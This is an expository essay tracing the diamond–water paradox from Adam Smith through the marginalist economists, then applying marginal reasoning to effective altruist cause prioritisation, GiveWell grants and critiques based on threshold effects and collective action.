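# The diamond–water paradox and marginal reasoning in effective altruism

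## Why diamonds cost more than water

The diamond–water paradox, or paradox of value, is that water is cheap although people die without it, while diamonds are expensive although almost everyone could do without them. Economists resolve it by distinguishing the value of all the water people have from the value of one more unit. Teachers use the example to introduce thinking "at the margin". Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and working lives, use it when they compare causes.

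Adam Smith gave the example its familiar form in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Book I, chapter IV. He wrote that the word "value" has two meanings. Value in use is how useful a thing is, and value in exchange is its power to buy other things, or roughly its price. Goods with a high value in use often have a low value in exchange, and the reverse. "Nothing is more useful than water", he wrote, yet it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any value in use but will buy a great quantity of other goods. Smith then set usefulness aside and examined how to measure price, which parts make it up, and why a good's market price differs from its natural price, which is just enough to repay the people who produce it.

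### How the passage became a puzzle

In *Doctoring Adam Smith*, the historian of economics Michael White (2002) called a story found in many textbooks a myth. According to the story, Smith could not explain the two prices, and nobody else could until the English economist William Stanley Jevons found the answer about a century later, in 1871. White pointed out that nobody has ever identified an economist of the period who declared the puzzle unsolved. He repeated the argument in his thesis, *A Mechanisation of Victorian Values* (2003).

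Smith explained the difference in price to his students at Glasgow in the 1760s, in the lectures on public regulation that survive as *Of Police* in AdamSmithWorks' edition. He told them that water is so plentiful that it costs only the trouble of lifting it, while diamonds are expensive because they are scarce. He said the market price of a good depends on how much people need it, how abundant it is relative to that need, and how rich the buyers are. To illustrate the influence of wealth, he described a merchant in the Arabian desert who paid 10,000 ducats for some water. The water would have been cheaper if the merchant had owned less. In a later passage from *The Wealth of Nations*, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Smith traced the demand for precious stones to their beauty and held that scarcity and the difficulty of mining them make people prize that beauty more.

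Smith did not invent the example. An editor's note in AdamSmithWorks traces it to John Law's *Money and Trade* of 1705 and to a later essay on coins by Joseph Harris, and cites Plato on the cheapness of water. Smith owned works by both Law and Harris, according to White.

Later economists turned Smith's comparison into a puzzle. White found that Jevons told a class in Manchester in 1876 that Smith had remarked on a "most difficult paradox", though Smith had made no such remark. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wrote that the failure to explain it had held economics back for almost a hundred years. At the University of Chicago, during celebrations of the 150th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*, Paul Douglas blamed the failure on Smith's thrifty Scottish dislike of show. Paul Samuelson, who studied under Douglas, presented the paradox as "a famous question that troubled Adam Smith"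 in the first edition of his textbook *Economics* (1948), and other textbook writers copied him.

White is right about Smith's state of mind, and the lectures are enough evidence to settle it. But explaining the two prices by plenty and scarcity does not connect a thing's price with its usefulness, and Smith's remark that a diamond has hardly any use makes the connection harder to see.

John Stuart Mill criticized that remark in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Following the essayist Thomas De Quincey, he complained that Smith had contrasted use with pleasure, as a moralist might, and so had passed judgment on other people's wants. In economics, a thing's use is its capacity to satisfy a desire or serve a purpose, and diamonds have plenty of it. Mill also argued that nobody will give more for a thing than the most he thinks it is worth to him, so its value in exchange can fall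 short of its value in use but never exceed it. Diamonds that sell for a high price must therefore have a high value in use to the people who buy them.

That explains the price of diamonds but not the price of water, which is far below its usefulness. Mill answered that whatever people can get without labour or sacrifice has no price, however much they need it. This is true of a spring beside the house, but it gives no way to work out how the price changes between the spring and the desert, as water gradually becomes harder to get. Mill wrote that nothing in the laws of value remained for any future writer to clear up, which Jevons later quoted as a rash thing to say of any science.

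### What the marginalists added to "scarcity"

Historians usually credit the next step to Jevons, to Carl Menger in Vienna, who also published in 1871, and to Léon Walras in Lausanne, who published in 1874. Stigler (1937), in *The Economics of Carl Menger*, wrote more carefully that the three "rediscovered" the theory. A retired Prussian official, Hermann Heinrich Gossen, had published it in 1854, but it attracted no attention. Jevons heard of the book only in August 1878, when a colleague found a copy in a German bookseller's catalogue. He could not read German, but from his colleague's account and the diagrams he concluded that Gossen had "completely anticipated me", and he said so in the preface to his second edition.

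In *The Theory of Political Economy*, Jevons began from the fact that how useful a substance is to a person depends on how much of it they already have. A quart of water a day keeps someone alive, and several gallons more are handy for cooking and washing. Beyond that, extra water hardly matters, and eventually it becomes a nuisance. Similarly, if a person's daily food is reduced by a tenth at a time, they scarcely miss the first tenth, clearly feel the loss of the second, suffer real harm at the third, and eventually near starvation. The food as a whole is worth as much as the person's life, but the first tenth lost is worth far less than a tenth of that.

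Jevons put this in the language of calculus. Let x be the quantity of a good and u its total utility, the whole benefit a person gets from it. Then du/dx, which he called the degree of utility, is the rate at which benefit grows with quantity. On a graph of du/dx against x, total utility is the area under the curve up to the quantity the person has, and the "final degree of utility" is the height of the curve at that quantity. Economists now call this height marginal utility. The more general term, which also covers things that nobody consumes, is marginal value, the benefit of one more unit given what is already there. Jevons's law was that the final degree of utility "ultimately decreases" as the quantity rises. This is a case of diminishing returns, in which each further unit adds less than the one before. On this account, water is cheap because people usually have so much of it that another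 pint would do next to nothing for them.

The idea also explains why scarcity affects price. Jevons wrote that scarcity prevents the fall in the final degree of utility. People run out of a scarce good before they can use it for their trivial wants. Scarcity alone does not give a good a price. A child's drawing of a horse is rarer than any diamond, but it fetches no money because no stranger wants even one copy.

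Menger reached the same conclusion without calculus. In *Principles of Economics* (1871), he ranked satisfactions from 10, for those on which life depends, down to 1, for a passing enjoyment. Each want has its own descending scale. For one man, the importance of food might start at 10 and fall to zero as he eats, while tobacco starts at 6. He chooses food while he is hungry, but once he has eaten enough that the next mouthful rates only a 6, the first pipe is worth as much to him as that mouthful, even though food as a whole matters far more to him than tobacco.

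Menger then imagined an isolated farmer with two hundred bushels of wheat, who uses it for food, seed, beer and whiskey, cattle feed and, last of all, pets. Because the bushels are all alike, one set aside for bread can hardly be worth more than one set aside for whiskey. Menger's follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later reduced the case to a settler with five sacks of grain, and economists remember his version. The settler needs one sack to stay alive until the next harvest and a second to keep up his strength. He feeds a third to his poultry, distils a fourth into brandy, and uses the fifth to feed some parrots that amuse him. If mice ruin the sack he had set aside for bread, he will eat the parrots' grain and give up the parrots. He would do the same if he lost any other sack, so each sack is worth exactly as much to him as the parrots are. If he had only two sacks, each would be worth as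 much to him as keeping up his strength, and if he had only one, it would be worth as much as staying alive.

Menger applied this reasoning to water more strictly than Jevons did. He held that where people have more water than they can use, a pail of it has no value, not even value in use, because no satisfaction depends on it. The pail acquires value when the supply falls low enough that losing it would leave some want unmet. Jevons agreed that a surplus pail has no value, but he preferred to keep both quantities and to identify Smith's value in use with total utility, which for water stays almost infinite.

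Walras called his version of the idea *rareté*, French for rarity, and defined it as the intensity of the last want that a given quantity satisfies. The name is a little misleading because it suggests how many units exist. The concept is the same as Jevons's final degree of utility, and Jevons welcomed Walras's work as an independent discovery of the theory.

### Total, average and marginal value

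Invented numbers can illustrate the distinction. Suppose a household has five units of water and two diamonds, and each further unit brings the following benefit, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Water | Diamonds |
|---|---:|---:|
| First unit | 1,000 | 50 |
| Second unit | 100 | 20 |
| Third unit | 10 | – |
| Fourth unit | 1 | – |
| Fifth unit | 0.1 | – |
| **Total value** | 1,111.1 | 70 |
| **Average value** | about 222 | 35 |
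| **Marginal value (last unit)** | 0.1 | 20 |

Total value is the benefit of the whole supply, and by that measure water wins by about sixteen to one. Average value is total value divided by the number of units. Water wins again, because the average spreads the enormous worth of the first unit over all five. At the margin the order turns round. The household's last diamond is worth 20 to it and its last unit of water 0.1, so if it had to give up one or the other it should give up the water. (Strictly, the last unit one has and the next unit one might get are different things. Jevons could treat them as the same because he let the units shrink towards nothing.)

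If the household loses four units of water, it still has one, worth 1,000, and two diamonds, the second still worth 20. Water is now worth more at the margin too, by fifty to one, and the household would give up both diamonds to keep its last unit. Only the amount of water has changed. Smith's merchant in the desert is in the same position.

The marginal value of water is a good guide to losing or gaining a little of it, but a very bad guide to a drought. With the same numbers, a household that loses one unit of water loses 0.1 in value. If it loses four units, it loses 0.1 + 1 + 10 + 100, or 111.1, whereas multiplying the marginal value by four would give only 0.4.

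### From marginal value to price

To get from here to prices, consider someone who can buy either good. Write MU_w and MU_d for the marginal utility of water and of diamonds, and p_w and p_d for their prices. A dollar buys 1/p_w units of water, so a dollar more on water adds MU_w/p_w to the buyer's benefit, and a dollar less on diamonds takes away MU_d/p_d. If the first amount is larger, the buyer gains by moving the dollar. As she moves more dollars, diminishing returns push the marginal utility of water down and that of diamonds up, and the gain shrinks. She has no reason to go on once

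MU_w/p_w = MU_d/p_d.

The equal-margin rule is that a budget is best spent when the last dollar does equal good in every use that receives money. A good whose first unit is not worth its price gets no money, and the equality does not hold for it. Gossen had the rule in 1854. Jevons derived it for a stock of barley that people can turn into bread, beer, spirits or cattle feed, and noted that brewing might stop in a famine. He added that people in besieged Paris ate a vast number of horses but kept some for transport, so even there the balance between uses never failed completely.

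Rearranged, the rule gives the ratio of the prices:

p_d/p_w = MU_d/MU_w = 20/0.1 = 200.

If the household in the table is content with its five units of water and two diamonds, a diamond must cost 200 times as much as a unit of water. If water costs 1 dollar a unit and a diamond costs 200 dollars, the last dollar spent on either brings a benefit of 0.1. If diamonds cost only 100 dollars, the last dollar spent on them would bring 0.2, and the household would want to move money from water to diamonds. The total values, 1,111.1 for water and 70 for diamonds, do not affect this calculation.

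The derivation assumes that people can buy goods in tiny, identical amounts, and White objects that the gems Smith had in mind were neither divisible nor alike. Jevons conceded in an unfinished book that neither utility nor cost could explain the price of a stone like the Koh-i-noor, which depended on the fancy of some monarch or rich buyer. The objection weakens the exact figure of 200 more than the reasoning behind it. Suppose that a third diamond would be worth 8 to the household, and that a dollar is worth 0.1 to it in other uses. The household will then buy exactly two diamonds at any price between 80 and 200 dollars. For indivisible goods, marginal utility gives a range of prices, which may be very wide for a unique jewel with one eager buyer.

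A high price also doesn't show that a thing does more good than a cheaper thing does for someone else. The rule only compares the ways one buyer could use their own money. Jevons remarked that losing £50 hurts a person with £100 a year far more than a person with £10,000 a year, who barely feels it. So a rich man may outbid a poor man for water that the poor man needs more. Smith made this point with his merchant's ducats.

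Production costs also affect price, through supply. Jevons wrote that cost of production determines supply, supply determines the final degree of utility, and the final degree of utility determines value. Miners dig for diamonds as long as the next stone will sell for more than it costs to find. Finding one takes a great deal of work, so they stop while buyers still want more stones quite badly. In most places, water takes so little work to collect that people keep going until another bucket is hardly worth carrying. Smith told his students in Glasgow that if there were ten thousand diamonds for every ten, they would become very cheap and everybody would buy them.

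## The case for judging causes by the next dollar

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with a given amount of money or work, using evidence and argument to decide how. *Thinking at the Margin*, a page on the movement's introductory website, opens with a dispute between Team Water and Team Diamonds. According to the page, both are right, because water has the higher average value and diamonds have the higher marginal value.

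Jevons contrasted marginal utility with total utility. For charities, it is more useful to warn people about the average, because anyone can calculate it by dividing what a charity achieved last year by what it spent. The result describes past donations, and a charity that did excellent work with its first million dollars may have nothing nearly as good to do with its tenth million.

### Good per dollar instead of price

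A shopper who buys one diamond too many notices, because she would rather have had something else. She shifts her spending until the ratio of her marginal values matches the ratio of the prices, so an observer can infer the first from the second. A donor who pays for mosquito nets does not use them herself, so if they go to families that already have enough, she will probably never find out. The families who needed the nets lack the money to bid for them.

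So price no longer measures what a thing is worth. The cost of a net still matters, but the donor has to estimate for herself how much good one more net would do. Good done per dollar replaces marginal utility per dollar in the equal-margin rule.

Shoppers tend to adjust their spending until the last dollar spent on each good benefits them about equally. No market does this across charities, so large gaps in effectiveness can persist. The philosopher Toby Ord writes that within global health alone some approaches are thousands of times more effective than others, and that if you pick two at random, one is on average a hundred times better. But a very effective approach is not always the best use of the next dollar. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and several big foundations already pursue it vigorously. That makes it less likely to be a top choice for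 new donors, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

This is the argument for looking for neglected problems, which receive few resources. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a problem that few have worked on should still have good ones left. 80,000 Hours adds the condition that others must be neglecting the problem for bad reasons. It thinks they often are, because society's ways of doing good are "far from efficient".

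Funders who want equal marginal returns have to adjust their spending deliberately to get them. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, makes its own grants in global health and also funds grants recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives. In Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), "equalizing marginal returns" is the biggest reason for the size of the grant. The two organisations measure good in different units, so staff at each assessed samples of the other's grants and worked out a conversion rate between the units.

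GiveWell is more sceptical than Coefficient Giving, which now multiplies GiveWell's estimates by 1.6 to allow for this, up from 1.18. Coefficient Giving also gives health 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, and has raised its estimate of health's share of the benefits from 50 to 77 percent. Together these revisions made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 percent better, although the programmes had not changed. On the new figures, the two organisations' margins for 2026 were roughly equal. An exchange rate that can move by 44 percent between reviews is too imprecise to detect small gaps, but the gaps Ord describes are far larger than that.

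### What GiveWell asks about a donation

*Thinking at the Margin* uses GiveWell as its first example because GiveWell wants to know what the next donation will do rather than what the average donation has done. An excellent charity can therefore be a poor place for more money. GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* lists room for more funding among its criteria, alongside evidence of effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and transparency. Room for more funding is how much more money a charity can use at about its present effectiveness.

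For example, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, slightly more than the year before, but the amount that went to its top charities fell from $302 million to $125 million (*Metrics Report 2025*, 2026). GiveWell attributed the drop to those charities' funding needs that year and said its view of their programmes had not meaningfully changed.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At $3 a net, the grant will buy 92 million nets and pay part of the cost of distributing them. But according to a footnote in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), it will provide only about 46 million nets that families would not otherwise have received. The Global Fund, an international body that finances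 much of the world's malaria control, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets in the country without the grant, and will now probably spend that sum on delivery alone. GiveWell therefore estimates the cost at about $6 per additional net. It expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

The funding gap exists because the Global Fund gives no single country more than 10 percent of its malaria money, and the Congo has so much malaria that its share cannot cover a nationwide campaign. GiveWell estimates that 16 of the 26 provinces would have gone without a campaign. This limit is the kind of bad reason for a gap that 80,000 Hours has in mind, since nobody had concluded that nets do not work in the Congo.

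GiveWell estimated that the grant would do about 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, a fixed standard of comparison. In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, Jack Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, objects to calling a charity "full" after such a gift, since almost any project can absorb more money somehow. He prefers to say that the grant sets a "price", and that the foundation's work in the Congo now has all the money it needs at about 16 times the benchmark. Even if the foundation's next project reached only 12 times the benchmark, that would be double the 6 times that GiveWell required at the time.

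The idea is good, but 16 is the wrong number for it because it is an average over the whole grant. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that growing confidence in the estimates led staff to include provinces closer to the threshold. The price in Lewars's sense is the figure for those provinces, which must be below 16.

Smaller organisations now make the same kind of case for themselves. During the EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week* (2025), they posted about what they would do with extra money, and only those that posted could enter the forum's donation election.

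### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

GiveWell can count nets and deaths. For problems such as nuclear war or factory farming there is often nothing comparable to count, and effective altruists use a rougher method. They ask how important a problem is, how tractable (how easy to make progress on) and how neglected. Coefficient Giving devised the framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula, in which importance becomes "scale" and tractability "solvability". Its current definition of solvability dates from 80,000 Hours (2017), in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. The formula is:

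good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Scale is the good done per % of the problem solved, solvability is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

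The third factor is the easiest to calculate. If people already spend R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar raises spending by a fraction of 1/R. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending on factory farming at under $100 million. Another million dollars would raise the first by about 0.0003 percent and the second by more than 1 percent.

Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, people spend $100 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 10 percent of it. Then solving 1 percent of the problem is worth 10 units, a 1 percent rise in spending solves about 0.1 percent of it, and an extra dollar raises spending by a millionth of 1 percent. Multiplying these three figures gives about a millionth of a unit per dollar, or one unit per million dollars.

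Each factor can rule a problem out. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a few institutes work on preventing it, so it scores very well on scale and neglectedness. But many scientists think it is very hard to prevent, which may be why so few try. The formula fails when nobody spends anything on a problem, because 1/R is then undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

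People can also manipulate the comparison by choosing how broadly to define a problem. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. Combining the scale of the broad problem with the spending on the narrow one gives a meaningless result.

According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation, and most use it as a checklist. Still, writing it out shows what the checklist assumes. The formula is always true because its terms cancel. But a less crowded problem offers more good per dollar, other things being equal, only if solvability stays about the same as spending grows, which depends on how returns diminish.

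### Logarithmic returns

Solvability stays the same if returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources brings the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. In symbols,

good = S·ln(R),

where ln is the natural logarithm and S combines the scale of the problem with its solvability. The good done by the next dollar is the slope of this curve, S/R, so ten times the spending means a tenth of the marginal value. (Estimating solvability from a whole doubling makes the first dollar look about 30 percent less useful than it is. The error is the same for every cause, so comparisons survive it.)

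Returns do not always diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in the backyard. Each dollar paid to haulers removes about as much trash as the one before, so the effect of the next dollar doesn't depend on how much the owner has already spent.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued on theoretical grounds that logarithmic returns are normal in areas with many different problems, such as a research field. He assumed that the difficulty of the problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not generally more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems costing $1 million each, ten costing $10 million and ten costing $100 million, all equally worth solving. If researchers start with the easiest, the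 first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion, so each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and does the same amount of good.

The argument does not depend much on the order of work. Cotton-Barratt got a similar curve when researchers know everything and start with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they know nothing and work on all the problems at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of his models, with 100 problems, raising the total investment from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 that the logarithmic rule predicts. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. He doubted that even this difference would appear in real fields, because it arises when the model runs out of problems, and in most fields more work raises more questions.

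A different argument applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt asked how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor, or to settle Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. Someone who cannot say whether a solution will take a thousand years of work or a million has no reason to think that one doubling of effort is more likely to produce it than the next. Each doubling therefore has about the same expected benefit, even though the actual benefit will arrive all at once.

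Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support for the rule in data on drug approvals, falling production costs and the history of research, all areas with long records. He accepted that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and many of the problems that interest effective altruists are in fields near their beginning. The rule is a sensible first guess for someone who knows little about a cause, but any more specific information should override it.

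### An example with two causes

Suppose the good done in a cause equals S·ln(R), where R is its annual funding and S reflects its importance and tractability. Cause A has S = 10 and receives $10 billion a year, while cause B has S = 1 and receives $100 million. The two are equally tractable, so the difference in S means that A is ten times as important. The next dollar does about S/R units of good, which is one billionth of a unit in A and ten billionths in B. It does ten times as much good in B because B is a tenth as important but has only a hundredth of the funding.

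As money moves into B, its advantage shrinks:

| Spending on B | Good from the next $1 million in B | Good from the next $1 million in A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| $200 million | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| $500 million | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| $2 billion | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Once B has $1 billion, the next dollar does as much good in either cause. The advice to favour B then no longer holds, and donors should give A $10 of every further $11 to keep its spending at ten times B's. B's tenfold advantage applied only to the first dollar. A donation of $900 million would do 2.3 units of good in B and 0.86 in A, a ratio of less than three.

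B also ranks higher for the first dollar under 80,000 Hours' scoring system, in which two points represent a factor of ten. A scores two points more than B for scale and four fewer for neglectedness, so B leads by two points, a tenfold advantage at the margin. But the organisation treats any difference of three points or less as closer to a toss-up, because the scores are so imprecise.

It also matters why B has so little money. Suppose the other funders follow the equal-margin rule perfectly but think B is worth only a tenth of what our donor thinks, so that S is 0.1. They will give it $100 million, because 0.1/100,000,000 equals 10/10,000,000,000, and will see no gap left to fill. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who values a thing several times more than other people do can expect to achieve that many times more, by their own values, by working on it. It applies this to future generations,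 whose interests it believes society greatly undervalues. But the donor loses this advantage if the other funders care as much as she does and rate B lower because they know it is hard.

In global health, the bar for funding has already started to fall. GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. As its funding projections rose, it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which could mean about $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). At the end of November, Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that more money "naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness"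 of GiveWell's grants, though he expected good opportunities to continue to exceed the available funds. The Against Malaria Foundation says in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use $4 to 5 billion of new money over six years. GiveWell has said it will tell donors if it ever has so much money that it thinks they could do more good elsewhere.

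## The case that the next dollar can mislead

Judging a donation at the margin means comparing what would happen with it and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so donors use shortcuts, such as looking at what a charity did with its last dollar or how little money a problem receives. Most critics of marginal reasoning object to these shortcuts, and a donor could accept all their objections and still compare the outcomes with and without her gift. The comparison itself can mislead when several donors could achieve more together than any of them could alone.

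### When returns come in lumps

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) criticise a method they call "myopic marginalism". An evaluator divides a charity's past benefits by its past costs or, with better data, the latest rise in benefits by the latest rise in costs. She then assumes that the next dollar will do about as much good, until the charity runs out of room for more funding. That assumption is safe only if benefits are continuous in scale, so that a slightly larger programme never does vastly more good than a slightly smaller one. The benefits of handing out mosquito nets are continuous in this way, but those of changing a law or a custom often aren't.

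Their simplest example is a lump of hardened magma in a field, which takes two people to lift. One person can't move it alone, but adding a second moves the whole lump, even though both work equally hard. If a farmer saw the first worker fail and concluded that a second wouldn't help either, she would never get the lump out of her field.

Customs can work the same way. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital mutilation, a family that spares its daughter harms her marriage prospects, yet every family would be better off if they all stopped. The first families that a charity persuades are worse off, at least for a while. Once enough families have stopped, the rest have no reason to carry on, and the custom collapses. Foot-binding in China ended within a generation after lasting a thousand years. An evaluator who had measured a campaign's benefits just before the collapse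 would have found almost none.

These are cases of increasing returns, in which each further unit of funding adds more than the one before, over some range. Suppose a law would do 1,000 units of good and will pass only if a campaign raises $10 million. Everybody knows the threshold, and no other money is coming. The first $9 million achieves nothing and the tenth million achieves 1,000 units, so the full $10 million averages 100 units per million. Suppose also that the best alternative does 40 units of good per million, however much it receives.

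A donor with $1 million should choose the alternative. A donor with $10 million should fund the campaign, which gives her 1,000 units instead of 400. But if she allocates her money a million at a time, always to the use where the next million does most, she will choose the alternative all ten times, because each million produces 40 units there and none in the campaign. She will finish with 400 units. Her allocation will still satisfy the equal-margin rule, which allows her to spend nothing on a use whose first unit isn't worth buying. The rule identifies the best budget only when returns diminish. When returns rise, she also has to compare what the whole sum would achieve in each use.

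Campaigners rarely know the threshold, which makes the problem easier. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $20 million, each million adds a 5 percent chance of success, worth 50 units. The law will still either pass or fail, but a small donor now does as much expected good per dollar as a large one. Uncertainty about other donors has the same effect. If the threshold is known to be $10 million but other gifts are equally likely to total anything from $0 to $20 million, there is a 5 percent chance that they will fall short by a million or less, in which case one more million will pass the law.

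This reply fails when people know fairly well where the threshold is and how much others will give. If the threshold must lie between $9 million and $11 million and nobody else is giving, the first nine million are still worthless, and the tenth and eleventh million are worth 500 units each. In a less extreme case, the threshold is most likely to be near $10 million and steadily less likely to be further away, towards $0 or $20 million. The first million is then worth 5 units and the tenth 95, and the first ten average 50. A donor who judged the campaign by its first million would underrate it by a factor of ten.

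The reply also needs some basis for the range of possible thresholds. If the threshold could lie anywhere up to $200 million, each million adds only a half-percent chance of crossing it, worth 5 units, and the alternative is clearly better. Côté and Steuwer think that donors who want to change customs usually know this little. They consider the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have assembled. Under this method, each of the two farmers gets credit for half a lump. Calculating the value requires knowing how many people the job takes, but nobody knows in advance how many families must abandon a custom before it collapses. The figure for foot-binding could not have been estimated from other countries, since only China practised it. An expected-value estimate needs only a range of thresholds and their probabilities,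 but donors have to guess these from the same limited evidence.

Côté and Steuwer conclude that mosquito nets and a campaign against child marriage cannot be reliably ranked, and that donors may reasonably support either. They reject the reply that nets at least have evidence behind them, because a test that would miss a good campaign until it succeeded cannot show that nets are better. They allow that a donor may prefer better-known odds, but deny that rationality requires it. They add that if all donors chose the safer option every time, the money would always go to health and income, leaving very little for liberty and justice.

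They are right about the test, but their conclusion is too strong. A campaign worth somewhere between 5 and 50 units per million is worse than an alternative worth 60 and better than one worth 2. The ranking is open only for alternatives between those limits. They concede something similar when they write that even unreliable estimates "may reliably favour some programmes over others". GiveWell's analysis of its Congo grant also shows that not every evaluator simply projects past returns forward.

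Economists expect firms in competitive markets to grow until returns stop rising, because a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and take their customers. Charities have no dependable equivalent, according to the forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*. The Against Malaria Foundation might borrow to expand and win over donors who follow cost-effectiveness, but a climate research institute that would improve with size might never convince anyone of it. The author, in a reply to a reader, credited Antonin Broi with the point that politics has built-in thresholds, because a bill gains nothing from extra votes until it has a majority.

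The same reader had cited evidence that research gets harder as a field advances. The author answered that the result depends on what one counts. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors. A donor who cares about the number of lives saved should likewise count lives rather than percentage improvements.

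Still, returns cannot keep rising forever, since a law cannot have more than a 100 percent chance of passing. A large funder can also estimate the average return on many possible campaigns, each at its proper size, and fund the best first. Her returns will then diminish from one campaign to the next even if they rise within each. Thresholds therefore matter most to someone deciding about a single project. Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns still largely holds, because it concerns fields with many separate problems.

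### When only a group can take the best option

In *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, Dietz (2019) describes two donors choosing between GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, and a group lobbying to remove immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbyists will succeed only if both donors support them.

| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor gives to the lobbyists |
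|---|---|---|
| **First donor gives to GiveDirectly** | 2 people leave poverty | 1 person |
| **First donor gives to the lobbyists** | 1 person | Millions |

If both give to GiveDirectly, neither can do better by switching alone, because the number of people helped would fall from two to one. Yet together they have left millions of people in poverty. Better information wouldn't help, since both could know every figure in the table and still not switch.

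Dietz was answering a dilemma that the philosopher Brian Berkey had posed for critics who want effective altruists to work on political reform. If one person's help would bring about a reform, effective altruism already recommends giving it. If it would not, she can do more good elsewhere, and asking her to waste her money is unreasonable. Dietz accepts this as an account of what each person should do. But he claims that the two donors also have an obligation as a group, and that effective altruism is "incomplete" because it covers only what they should do as individuals.

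The two obligations cannot conflict. If a group has produced the best outcome it can, no member could have improved on it by acting differently, because then the group could have done better. But as the table shows, every member can do the best they can given what the others do, and the group can still fall short of its best outcome.

One reply needs no new kind of obligation. The donors can treat their two gifts as one block and compare its uses, one of which would help two people and the other millions. This is still marginal reasoning, but with a bigger unit, just as the household in a drought had to value all its lost water together. Côté and Steuwer note that Berkey gave this reply to Dietz, proposing that effective altruists pool their resources and support whatever is best at the margin for the larger sum.

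The reply works well for a foundation that controls hundreds of millions of dollars and has the staff to assess large grants, because it can commit the whole block itself. Separate donors first have to assemble the block. Dietz suggests "team reasoning", in which each person works out the best plan for the group and then does her part in it. He adds that she may first check whether she expects the others to do theirs. With that check, the original problem can recur, because two donors who each expect the other to choose GiveDirectly will both choose it.

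Conditional pledges avoid this problem. Each donor can promise to fund the lobbyists if the other does, and to give to GiveDirectly otherwise. The promise does no harm if the other donor refuses and helps millions if she agrees, so each has a reason to make it even if she considers only the effects of her own choice. Crowdfunding sites do something similar when they refund everyone unless a project reaches its target.

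A lottery can also help donors reach a threshold. If ten people with $1 million each pool their money and draw one of them at random to decide where it all goes, each has a one-in-ten chance of directing $10 million. In the earlier example with a known threshold, that chance is worth 100 units to each donor, compared with 40 for giving separately to the alternative.

Neither device shows the group how much is enough. Dietz was unsure whether effective altruists had ever been in the position he described. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can had given about $25 million to charities they considered highly effective. They could have spent it in 2016 opposing Brexit or Donald Trump's presidential campaign, both of which won narrowly. But Hillary Clinton lost even though her campaign outspent Trump's by about $370 million, so another $25 million seems unlikely to have changed that result.

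Dietz also worries, more practically, that people who look for neglected problems will avoid elections and institutions, which attract a lot of attention, even after their movement has grown large enough to influence them. One can share this worry without accepting collective obligations, because the problem may come from assuming that returns always diminish and that a newcomer should look for the easy gains others have missed. Both assumptions suit a small movement better than a large one.

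The forum post *EAs forgot what marginal means* draws a related distinction between marginal advice and advice about what everybody should do, which is close to its opposite. Marginal advice is about the best move for the next person, given everyone already working on a cause. The post also objects to declaring some future inevitable and then reasoning as if it had already happened. That is a fair complaint about false certainty, but donors cannot take the present as their baseline either, because what matters is what others would do later without the gift. The mistake in Dietz's example is treating a choice as fixed when a phone call might change it.

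### Whether neglect is a good sign

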